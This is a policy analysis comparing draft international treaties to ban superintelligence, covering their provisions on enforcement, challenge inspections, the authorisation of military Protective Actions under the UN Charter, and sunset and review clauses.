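The September draft protects best against collusion, and the November draft protects best against a takeover by a single power. Protection against collusion seems more important, because any ban needs Washington and Beijing, the two governments that could most easily abuse it. The November draft is probably easier to sign, though, and the September Council would protect nobody if those two governments refused to join.

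Some newer proposals spread power more widely. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (July 2026) calls for a funded seat for developing countries in global AI governance. The funding matters because, although the September draft gives every state a vote in the Conference, a ministry with no AI specialists can't do much with that vote.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a more radical arrangement, in which an international organisation would control computing resources, but every participating nation would also have substantial means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. This extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states deter one another from rushing to build powerful AI by threatening to disable each other's projects. Under the plan, countries like France and Britain would take the first steps.

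Nobody could capture such a system by taking over its centre, and a worried government could act even if the organisation were deadlocked. But a government that wanted to cripple a foreign competitor could also act without approval. The November draft has two potential abusers at the top, while this plan could have dozens, each able to claim that it was preventing a catastrophe.

### National governments as the enforcers

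National officials, not these councils or networks, would search offices, make arrests and bring prosecutions. The November draft relies on governments even more than the September draft does, because it has member states monitor the declared chips while the Technical Body coordinates. In the September draft, the agency itself monitors them.

This avoids a world police force, and in many countries it would subject enforcement to local courts and an elected legislature. It's also how states usually carry out treaties. Scher and colleagues note that the US Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

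The same obligation could affect people very differently from one country to the next. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government might bring private chips into declared facilities under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Article V itself doesn't mention compensation, so a company elsewhere would get whatever its own country's law provided, which in some countries would be nothing.

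An authoritarian government would gain a lot from joining the treaty. It can already question scientists and encourage colleagues to report one another, but the treaty would change how other governments reacted. Democracies that might normally protest the arrest of a well-known computer scientist would find it harder to do so if the charge was illegal AI research and they had spent years urging the same government to enforce the ban more vigorously.

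One of Scher and colleagues' two replies to this worry is that much of what the ban would require already exists. The United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, and it controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. So the ban would need fewer new powers than it might seem to, at least in America. This is less reassuring about abuse, since a government can abuse an old power as easily as a new one, and many countries would have to build capacities they now lack.

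The other, stronger reply is that without a ban, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if its makers can control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. A chip register seems much less dangerous by comparison. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is close should take this argument seriously. But it only supports having a ban, and doesn't help anyone choose between a ban with strict limits on national police and one without them. Scher and colleagues write that safeguards against domestic misuse "could be implemented", which leaves the decision to the governments that the safeguards would restrain.

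### Testing the plan on a one-party state

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators being sufficiently independent of politics, which is doubtful under China's political system. During a policy sprint hosted by Apart Research and ControlAI, one participant looked for ways Phase 0 of the plan could fail in China. The participant identified four assumptions in the plan, compared each with episodes from Chinese regulation, and wrote a short scenario of how it might break down. This method can show that a failure is plausible, but not how likely it is.

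The plan assumes that regulators can resist pressure. In China, regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and favoured companies. The participant cites failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s. In the scenario, a regulator first accepts one under-reported training run and then one rigged test. Such small concessions accumulate until a laboratory is approaching superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit.

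Local officials could thwart a ban even if the regulator in Beijing were determined to enforce it. Their careers depend on growth and investment, and an AI company can bring both to a poor province. During the clean air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

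Companies could also evade the rules. The participant imagines a laboratory that uses grey-market chips to train several pieces of a model, each below the licensing threshold. Its internal review board approves every piece, and the laboratory then merges them into a much more capable model. This could happen in any country, but the participant thinks weak internal oversight makes it more likely in China, and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data.

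The last assumption is that the national government will keep wanting the ban. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, it has less to lose by defecting. The participant expects this to be the biggest obstacle for any ambitious treaty, and notes that the United States, as the current leader, faces a similar temptation.

Some of the proposed remedies are modest. *A Narrow Path* could drop its requirement that regulators be independent and require competence and verifiability instead, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside agencies that sit within Party-led ministries. International staff could supply equipment and training to local governments, which would also be a tactful way to monitor them. China could get prestigious roles in GUARD and access to advanced chips with built-in controls, so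 that it would have something to lose by leaving the treaty.

Other remedies would give the central government more power. The participant suggests that the Communist Party committees inside technology companies and research institutes enforce the rules, and cites evidence that greater Party involvement was associated with more transparent food safety regulation. This may well make evasion harder. But the study is mainly about how China might enforce a ban too weakly, and a Party committee that can stop an illegal training run can also decide which researchers are politically reliable. The participant admits that more central control conflicts with independent regulation and has its own risks.

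Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, two of the plan's co-authors, gave feedback on the work before it appeared. The participant thanks them for it but doesn't report any disagreement. The participant ends fairly hopefully, treating a workable agreement with China as possible and suggesting that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the greater obstacle.

The study's most useful idea for preventing abuse is the nuclear comparison. Even if a treaty can't make national regulators independent, it can let outsiders check them for excessive enforcement as well as laxity. Each government could report every year how many people it had questioned, searched and charged under the ban, and the Technical Body could publish the figures next to its estimate of how many researchers the country has. A state that had questioned 3,000 people to supervise 200 researchers would then be expected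 to explain why.

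## Findings of breach, sanctions and force

If other governments don't accept a state's explanation, they can accuse it of breaking the treaty. Article XI of both 2025 drafts lets any member raise a concern about any other. The same procedure applies to a state accused of hiding chips and to one accused of bombing another state's chips, because the article expressly covers the misuse of Protective Actions.

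### From complaint to finding

Suppose Norway suspects that a data centre in Malaysia is training a forbidden model. Norway notifies Malaysia and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. Malaysia must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) allows ten days for a similar reply, but the drafters think even five days may be too long because AI develops quickly (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution*).

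The concern about delay is justified. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 2.3 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a secret project of that size could finish two forbidden runs before Malaysia had to answer. A project with 1,000 chips would need about 23 days, so the procedure might catch it in time. But Norway can request a challenge inspection under Article X without waiting for the reply, and the Council can also propose one if its own analysts find something suspicious.

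If the reply doesn't settle the matter, Norway can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares the relevant information it holds. It may also have the technical staff compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. This stage has no deadline. The five-day reply is Malaysia's only guaranteed chance to defend itself, since Article XI provides no hearing. The article also sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Council to publish its reasons.

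The September Council can find a violation by majority vote. The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. The draft has no other rule by which the Council could reach a finding, so the natural reading is that the United States and China must both agree. A lawyer could still argue that the Council is reacting, not being proactive, when it rules on a complaint.

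After a finding of breach, the Council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, or require the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions and recommend Protective Actions, but it can't order other governments to carry these out.

Article XI doesn't require the penalty to fit the violation, although Article IX does when governments punish researchers. On a literal reading, a country that updated its chip register a week late could lose its chips. A coalition agreement that eva b proposed on LessWrong has more graduated penalties, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. These penalties are mainly meant to press outsiders to join a ban, and economic isolation would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. But graduated penalties give a state a reason to stop early.

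The CWC's council takes the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the new Council could do the same. The Security Council can make sanctions binding on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The CWC also encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. Neither 2025 draft includes that option in Article XI, so a state that the new Council wrongly condemned would have to ask that same Council to reconsider.

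### Who can order an inspection

A challenge inspection can clear a state of suspicion or expose a breach. After the Council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. The clause doesn't limit them to looking for computer equipment, so if the site were a hospital's data centre, they could search the bags of nurses leaving work.

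Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. This helps keep out spies. The technical staff maintain lists of approved people to prevent delays. But the drafts have no rule for what happens if a government rejects every name, or for who acts as the requesting state when the Council proposes the inspection itself.

A country has to accept no more than 20 challenge inspections a year, or about one every 18 days. The limit is the same for Singapore as for the United States. Under the September draft, a majority of the Council can both approve inspections and raise the limit, so the limit offers little protection against a hostile majority. Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto any inspection of their own sites, so in practice the limit matters only to other countries.

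The drafters modelled these inspections on the CWC, and they quote its rule that every member may request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. But they reversed the voting rule in Article IX of the CWC, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Council members may vote to stop an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

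| | Chemical Weapons Convention | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection proceeds | No inspection | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 8 of 15 to start it | United States and China to start it |
| Vote of an accused council member | Doesn't count | Counts as one vote | Can block the inspection |

The CWC's rule makes it easier for a powerful country to harass a weak one with repeated requests, but it also lets the weak country demand an inspection of the powerful one. Combining it with the limit of 20 a year might work well, since that would contain the harassment. The November rule could hurt an innocent country, because either power could block an inspection that would have cleared it.

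Governments may not use a procedure even when it is easy. None requested a challenge inspection during the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably in part because requesting one amounts to a public accusation.

### What Article XII permits

Article XII authorises "a State Party" to take Protective Actions, so a single government may judge the evidence and act before any inspection or finding. Article I commits members to the dispute procedure to reduce unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII doesn't require anyone to complete it first. Scher and colleagues hope that rulings will come quickly enough for governments to wait, but concede that no agreement could force a government to wait.

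The acting state needs "credible evidence" that somebody is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to. That evidence can be wrong, and the presumption about unauthorised runs above the limits means the state does not have to show what the developer was trying to build. The target can be a member, a company or a country that never joined. Accusing a non-member of violating the treaty is odd, since treaties normally bind only the states that accept them.

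The action must be necessary and proportionate. The law of self-defence sets the same conditions, but they restrain states less when the feared harm is human extinction. If a government sincerely believes that a project could kill everyone, almost any attack that stops it will seem proportionate. The conditions may still prevent some abuse, because a state that could have disabled a data centre by cutting its power would struggle to explain why it bombed the surrounding town.

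Protective Actions "should" be a last resort. Before acting, a state must try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But this duty doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large training run can finish within days, while sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect, so the exception could cover most cases in which a state would consider an attack.

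The permitted acts include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. States may also disable "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development", which could include a power station that supplies a data centre. The list isn't exhaustive, and the article doesn't expressly rule out attacks on researchers. States must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is too loose because it lets the needs of the mission outweigh the duty to protect people. The ordinary law of war would still forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.

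The firmest limits are on what the attacker may gain. A state may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military goals. The article also prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. An army could therefore hold a chip factory temporarily, and the draft sets no deadline for it to leave. Outsiders would notice an annexation immediately but would find it harder to prove that a strike on an AI laboratory was meant to weaken a rival's economy.

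The acting state must publish a statement when the action begins, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, set conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they are met. It needn't include evidence, so a government could comply fully without giving anyone a way to check whether the target was dangerous.

An action must end if any one of three things happens:

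- The enforcing body certifies that the dangerous activities have stopped.
- The target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips or other assets.
- The acting state decides that the threat has abated.

Certification could be a real restraint under the September draft, because the agency can end the legal basis for an attack without the attacker's consent. But the wording needs tidying, because one paragraph of *Article XII* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies leaves verification to "AIAI", a body the treaty never creates. The November draft refers to certification by the coalition. If that means a Council decision, the United States or China could veto the certificate that would end the legal basis for its own attack.

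Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action that meets the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. These commitments could prevent a limited strike from starting a war, but only if the country that was struck agrees that the strike was measured. Otherwise, it might claim a right to respond with force. The commitments would not bind countries outside the treaty.

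The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action, and in the September version it reports to the Conference of the Parties. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the measures in Article XI. These measures are much better suited to a state that has hidden chips than to one that has killed people by mistake, and they don't include compensation for the victims.

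### A strike on the wrong data centre

Imagine that Indonesia joins the treaty. Ninety days after the treaty takes effect, American intelligence finds an unregistered Indonesian building with the computing capacity of 5,000 H100s. The chips are exchanging large amounts of data, as they would in a training run. At half speed, they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just under five days, so the United States decides it can't wait five days for a reply. It bombs the building, killing six people.

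The building held a supercomputer that was forecasting the monsoon. Weather models also require chips to exchange a lot of data, which explains the mistake. Indonesia still had 30 of its 120 days left to register the machine.

Under the September draft, Indonesia could accuse the United States of misusing Protective Actions. The United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days, and the Council would have to review the strike in any case. No clause bars the United States from voting on its own conduct, but it would have only one of 15 votes, and eight other members could find against it. The Council would report to a Conference in which Indonesia has a vote.

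A finding wouldn't be certain even if every fact came out. Washington could argue that it needed only credible evidence and acted reasonably on what it knew. Article XII doesn't specify whether the Council should judge necessity by the information available at the time or by what investigators learn later. Judging by hindsight might deter a government from stopping a real superintelligence project. Using the information available at the time seems fairer, but the attacker would have to show reviewers that information, and the article doesn't require this.

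Under the November draft, Indonesia could make the same complaint, but the text seems to require consensus for a finding, which would let the United States block one. The United States could also veto a ruling by the Technical Body, and Indonesia would apparently need American consent even to speak at the Council's meeting.

China could still condemn the strike publicly. It might also impose sanctions, arguing that the strike wasn't measured and that the promise against reprisals therefore didn't apply. China would then be making that judgment alone, as the United States did when it judged the Indonesian building. Both nuclear powers could believe they were following the treaty while the Council remained unable to act.

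Excluding the accused state from the vote would improve the September draft, and the CWC already does this when its council votes on whether to stop an inspection. The same rule would barely work in the November draft, because the United States and China are the only members of its Council and each would be the sole judge of the other, which neither is likely to accept. That Council needs outsiders to review its members' use of force, perhaps a panel drawn by lot from the other member states and given access to the secret evidence.

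Even a September finding might not harm the United States much. The Council could call for sanctions, but other governments might be afraid to impose them, and the United States could veto any Security Council sanctions. The loss of trust would probably hurt it more, since allies might refuse to share intelligence or to let it use their airbases for the next strike.

### Why the drafters wrote force into the treaty

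Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit, but they chose to state it because they consider deterrence central to the ban. A government is less likely to risk a secret project if it knows that force may follow. Explicit permission also lets the drafters set limits on force, such as the ban on regime change. In an August 2025 talk, Scher also listed destroying infrastructure as a possible response to violators.

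The proposals cite precedents in which states have already used sabotage or military force. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of weapons in Iraq. Iraq obstructed them, and the dispute eventually led to the Desert Fox bombing campaign in 1998.

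These cases are much weaker evidence that such actions are lawful or wise. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. The drafters' account of Iraq also stops in 1998, five years before the United States and Britain invaded, largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. That history is relevant to a clause that lets one government act on evidence it considers credible.

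Both drafts base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Apart from self-defence, the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force under Article 2(4) unless the Security Council authorises it, as the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, explains. Training an AI isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that hasn't yet developed.

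The drafts permit force only if a developer is pursuing superintelligence or about to start. That is different from an imminent attack, because the developer may be years from building anything dangerous and may not intend to harm anyone. The argument that it would be too late to defend against a superintelligence once it attacked is a serious reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that Article 51 already permits such strikes.

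A new treaty can't easily make the change by itself. Koplow (2016) considered whether a nuclear disarmament treaty could give a veto-proof body the power to order military sanctions. He argued that a treaty couldn't get around the UN Charter this way, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. If so, the permission in Article XII may have no legal effect when it conflicts with the Charter.

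Consent might provide a better legal basis for using force against members. A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, so signing the treaty might count as permission in advance. It is doubtful that this permission would remain valid if the government withdrew it just before an attack. It also wouldn't cover countries outside the treaty, which are among the most likely targets.

Some scholars would relax the law but keep stricter limits than the drafts do. Weise (2010) proposed allowing a state to use preventive force only when nuclear weapons specifically threatened it. Requiring a specific threat would restrict very little in the case of superintelligence, because both drafts treat superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member. But Weise would also deny the right to any state that wasn't honouring its own non-proliferation and disarmament obligations. The drafters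 should borrow this condition, because it would prevent a government with a secret AI project from claiming legal authority to bomb a competitor.

The Charter also bans threats of force, and a clause intended to deter states by announcing possible airstrikes looks a lot like such a threat. Governments have made threats despite the ban, however. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that nuclear powers have done so since the start of the nuclear age, including when the Soviet Union threatened Britain, France and Israel during the 1956 Suez Crisis.

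Scher and colleagues are probably right that governments would attack a project they believed could kill everyone, whatever the treaty allowed. That makes the limits in Article XII worth having, but it weakens the case for permitting force. A treaty could decline to authorise attacks and still require any state that uses force against an AI project to publish its reasons, show its evidence to independent reviewers, and withdraw when the project ends. Potential violators would still have reason to fear a strike. The attacking state would lose the promise against reprisals and some legal cover, so it might check its evidence more carefully.

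### Tribunals and the Security Council

Miotti's compute-cap treaty gives no state permission to attack another. Governments must investigate credible threats and report suspected projects to the Security Council, and a hotline would let national leaders talk directly. Each government must also prepare and regularly test an emergency plan to detect and halt dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model. Independent evaluators would need a further agreement to enter a country, and members promise only to negotiate one in good faith.

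Members must settle disputes peacefully but may choose the method, so a government can avoid a ruling by continuing to negotiate. The Security Council could act against a small country, but a permanent member could veto action against itself or an ally. Miotti's system is therefore much harder to abuse than Article XII, though it would do much less to stop a determined great power. In the Indonesian example, the United States could not cite a clause in its defence, but there would be no treaty body to rule on Indonesia's complaint.

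The tribunal in Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* would appeal to Indonesia because judges, rather than the government that ordered the strike, would decide whether it was justified. How much this helped would depend on the tribunal's jurisdiction. If it could hear a case only when both sides agreed, the United States could block this one by refusing. If it could rule on AI development but not on the use of force, it might confirm that the supercomputer was harmless but be unable to condemn the attack.

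The tribunal would also need the power to issue urgent orders, because if it could rule only after a government had acted, it would be more useful for awarding compensation than for preventing mistakes. A judge who could review the American evidence within a day might have asked for a satellite image or a call to the Indonesian weather agency before anyone died. Governments would hesitate to show secret intelligence to foreign judges, but they might accept a few judges with security clearance.

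Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court when designing a ban's enforcement, though it does not claim that the court is best practice. The court's prosecutor can ask the judges to authorise an investigation even if no government has requested one. A similar official could investigate a strike that the victim was too frightened to report. But the court tries individuals, not states, so an AI tribunal would need wider jurisdiction to order the United States to compensate Indonesia. The tribunal would also depend on governments to carry out its judgments, as the International Criminal Court does.

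In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence for using force against Nicaragua and held that the United States owed compensation. The country had stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

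## How long the ban lasts and how it could end

Four kinds of treaty provision, which are easy to confuse, can affect how long a ban on superintelligence binds a country. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the members renew it. A review clause requires the members to meet periodically to assess the treaty, but it need not let them end it. A lifting condition describes what must be true before the restrictions stop. A right to leave lets one country withdraw while the ban continues for everyone else.

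Neither 2025 draft has a sunset clause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends one for a treaty that would cap training computation, assuming the NATO countries and China had signed it.

| | September draft | November draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | None | None | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Review clause | Every three years | Every three years | None, apart from the decision at five years |
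| Lifting condition | None in the articles | Suggestions in the paper, but none in the articles | Members try to agree on one within five years |
| Right to leave | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice | Four months' notice |

The 2025 drafts are of "unlimited duration", but they could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members of any treaty can end it if they all consent. A new treaty can also replace an old one. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* notes that the World Trade Organization absorbed the 1947 trade agreement. Finally, a treaty can become useless if an important member leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

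A ban on training could also end without a formal termination. Finke points out that raising a computation limit far enough amounts to terminating the agreement. Under the September draft, a majority of the Council could do this by approving a higher limit. Building superintelligence would still be illegal under Article I, but nothing would stop a company from training at any scale until somebody showed that it was building superintelligence.

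### What "20 years" means in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* uses 20 years as a planning target, the minimum time its measures have to work. Its summary seeks a response that would solve the problem "for at least 20 years", and the Phase 0 measures, if countries carry them out correctly, are expected to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20. At least one reader has called the proposal a 20-year moratorium, but the summary's wording doesn't support reading it as a ban with a 20-year term.

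The summary sets no date on which a regulator would lose its power to dissolve companies or revoke licences. Phase 2 envisions powerful AI under human control, but reaching that point wouldn't automatically repeal anything from Phase 0. Countries would adopt these measures through their own laws, so a parliament could add an expiry date. It would probably want other parliaments to choose the same date, because otherwise the first country whose law expired could restart the race.

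### A review that can't end anything

Under both 2025 drafts, a review conference meets three years after the treaty takes effect, then every three years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the five years usual in nuclear and biological arms control because AI changes quickly. They think it may need to be shorter still.

The conferences would check whether members were achieving the treaty's purposes and carrying out its provisions. A ban could pass this test long after anyone needed it. If every data centre had cameras and nobody had trained a large model for 30 years, a conference could record a complete success. Neither draft has the conference consider whether the danger still exists, and neither lets it end the treaty or suspend any of the enforcing body's powers.

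The conference matters more in the November draft, which gives countries outside the Council no vote but entitles them to an invitation. If a hundred governments complained there about the same abuse, they would be hard to ignore, and journalists would hear about it. But the Council convenes the meeting and needn't answer the complaints. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have used its review conferences to add confidence-building measures, but these aren't binding.

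The review would be much more useful if the Council had to respond when a majority of members voted that a restriction was no longer necessary. It could be given, say, 90 days to publish its reasons for keeping the restriction. The Council could still keep restrictions that would be dangerous to lift, but it could no longer continue one by never discussing it.

### Who would say that the danger has passed

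Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that lists specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The 2025 drafts look normal in omitting them too, but the comparison is a bit misleading. Nobody expects a banned weapon such as nerve gas to become safe, whereas Scher and colleagues want people to be able to build superintelligence eventually, so their ban needs some way of recognising when that time has come.

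Scher and colleagues write that lifting the restrictions "may" depend on several conditions: a years-long record of solved alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They add that the details are open to debate. The articles include none of these conditions, so the Council could lift the ban before they are met or keep it after they all are.

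The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give ordinary people a say, at least in principle.

No text specifies who would decide whether any of these conditions has been met. The table lists plausible candidates and the reasons they might have for keeping the ban.

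| Condition | Who might certify it | What they could gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A record of solved alignment problems | Alignment researchers | Funding and influence while the problem remains open |
| Scientific consensus | A panel that governments appoint | Continued posts, and favour with governments that want the ban to last |
| Controls on misuse | Police and intelligence agencies | The monitoring powers that the ban gives them |
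| A globally monitored project | The governments running the ban | Control over who may build powerful AI |
| Public buy-in | National governments, using votes or polls | Possibly a lot, if their rivals are ahead |

AI companies would have the opposite bias, because they would gain enormously if the ban ended. Finke expects them to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. A panel full of their former employees could be as biased as one full of inspectors. The best judges would be people whose jobs don't depend on the decision, but most people who understand the subject well enough have worked for one side or the other.

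The alignment record raises a more basic difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in AIs so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure, and the ban stops anyone from building those AIs. Researchers could therefore succeed for 15 years with the models they were allowed to study, and a cautious judge could still honestly say that this proved little about superintelligence. An official who wanted to keep the ban forever could give the same reason.

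If expert consensus can end the ban, the treaty needs to say what percentage of experts counts as a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62% put the risk lower. If a treaty lifted the ban once a set percentage of experts put the risk below 10%, that survey would have ended the ban at a threshold of 60% but not at 90%. Whoever set the threshold and chose the experts would therefore largely determine whether the ban ended.

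The members could reduce this discretion by setting the experts narrower problems. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, where everyone knows in advance what has to be solved. The members might demand, for example, AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, or a model whose every output researchers could explain. These tests would be harder to manipulate, although many developers consider provably safe AI unachievable.

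They could also be wrong. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful output, and no single tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition for lifting the ban had been that no tester could succeed on all ten, whether it was met would have depended on who was allowed to try.

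Controls on misuse look easier to measure because incidents can be counted, but the count would be weak evidence for deciding when to end the ban. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Anyone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident on purpose, and an intelligence agency would be well placed to do it. A decade without incidents wouldn't prove much either, since it would show only that the permitted AIs had caused none.

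Finke warns that if a treaty couldn't end until a particular country joined a global project, that country could keep the treaty in force by staying out. In the November draft, this would give the United States and China a way to block an ending besides their votes.

Requiring public buy-in to lift the ban would give a say to people who don't work for the enforcing body. But the public would learn about the danger largely from that body, which could keep reassuring results secret. And a government that doesn't hold competitive elections would presumably be the one certifying what its people think. A treaty could instead require a vote in each national legislature, which would be an imperfect measure of public support but at least a visible one.

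Some proposals specify who would decide whether to lift the ban. Miotti would leave the decision to his proposed agency. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a different approach in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers would pause only after the AI safety institutes had found the risks unacceptable. An institute that wanted more power would then have to make a finding that outsiders could challenge, whereas under the 2025 drafts it would only have to remain unconvinced that the risks were acceptable.

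### What happens if the two governments disagree

The choice of default matters especially in the November draft because the Council acts, in MIRI's words, "by unanimous consensus". With two members, either one could keep an unlimited ban in place by refusing to end it, or let a ban that needs renewal lapse by refusing to renew it.

| What the two members want | Unlimited ban | Ban that needs renewal |
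|---|---|---|
| Both want to continue | Continues | Continues |
| One wants to continue and one wants to stop | Continues | Ends |
| Both want to stop | Ends | Ends |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, but the situation it describes could arise often. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of wanting to continue whenever the question arises, and that they decide independently. An unlimited ban would then have a 99% chance of surviving each decision, and a renewable one an 81% chance. A ban with five-year terms needs three renewals to last 20 years, and its chance of getting all three would be only about 53%. This shows how quickly the risk accumulates when either member can end the ban by refusing to sign, but it is not a forecast, because real governments watch each other and don't decide afresh every five years.

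Because the ban lasts indefinitely by default, one impatient government can't legally end it alone. A US president who believed that American companies were about to solve alignment, for example, would have to persuade Beijing first. The indefinite term also prevents blackmail. If the ban needed renewal, either member could threaten to let it expire unless the other gave way on tariffs or Taiwan, and the threat would be most effective if the other side believed that expiry could kill everyone.

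Requiring the ban to be renewed at regular intervals protects against a government that benefits from keeping it in place. A country that was behind in AI when the ban began might be happy to hold its rival back indefinitely, and if the ban had no time limit, it could do so without giving a reason. Each renewal would also require both governments to defend the enforcing body's record, even if no one had proved an abuse.

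Neither default helps a third country, because it has no vote either way. The default would also not matter much in a Council of 15 that voted by majority, since eight members at a full meeting could renew a ban or end it. But the September draft requires the consent of every member country, not just a Council vote, to formally end the treaty, so one country out of 190 could keep it in force.

### Should the ban have an end date?

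Scher and colleagues argue against planning for a short halt. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Even if researchers solved it quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. If a treaty allows a long halt, leaders can end the halt early once they decide the danger has passed, whereas extending a treaty that is about to expire is much harder.

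Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AIs to do the alignment research themselves, even though a few years might then be enough. They don't rule out that this could work, but they doubt that early human-level AIs could solve the problem quickly. They also point out that those AIs would have to be either aligned already or safely controllable, which is much of what the research was supposed to achieve.

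An end date would also distort behaviour before it arrived. Finke expects developers who were confident the treaty would expire to spend its final years preparing, so it might have to become stricter towards the end. The 2025 drafts make this problem worse by letting companies keep and use their chips. A company running 100,000 H100s at half speed would need about 23 days after expiry to complete a training run a hundred times larger than the old limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Lobbyists could also time their efforts to the end date.

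The main argument for a fixed end date is that any other condition is harder to judge. With a date, nobody has to certify that the enforcing body has gone too far, so nobody can block that finding, and everyone will notice if inspectors are still working after the date passes. A date may also persuade governments to sign, because they can't predict how their view of AI will change. Finke rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability and precedent but low for accuracy, meaning that it is a poor guide to the real danger.

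Finke's own proposal tries to avoid this problem. A new organisation would spend the first five years writing the conditions for relaxing the limits. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The members would have to accept the conditions, so the decision would not rest with an organisation that gains from delay. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or terminate it. But an extension also needs agreement, so the ban would apparently end if they could agree on nothing, which is when a race would be most likely. The proposal allows a smaller group of members to approve the next phase if unanimity looks hopeless.

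Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. The NPT began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so a treaty with an end date can survive if most members value it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments completed the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but it ended in 2002 because the United States withdrew. When a treaty depends on two members, a duration clause can't do much to preserve it once one of them no longer wants it.

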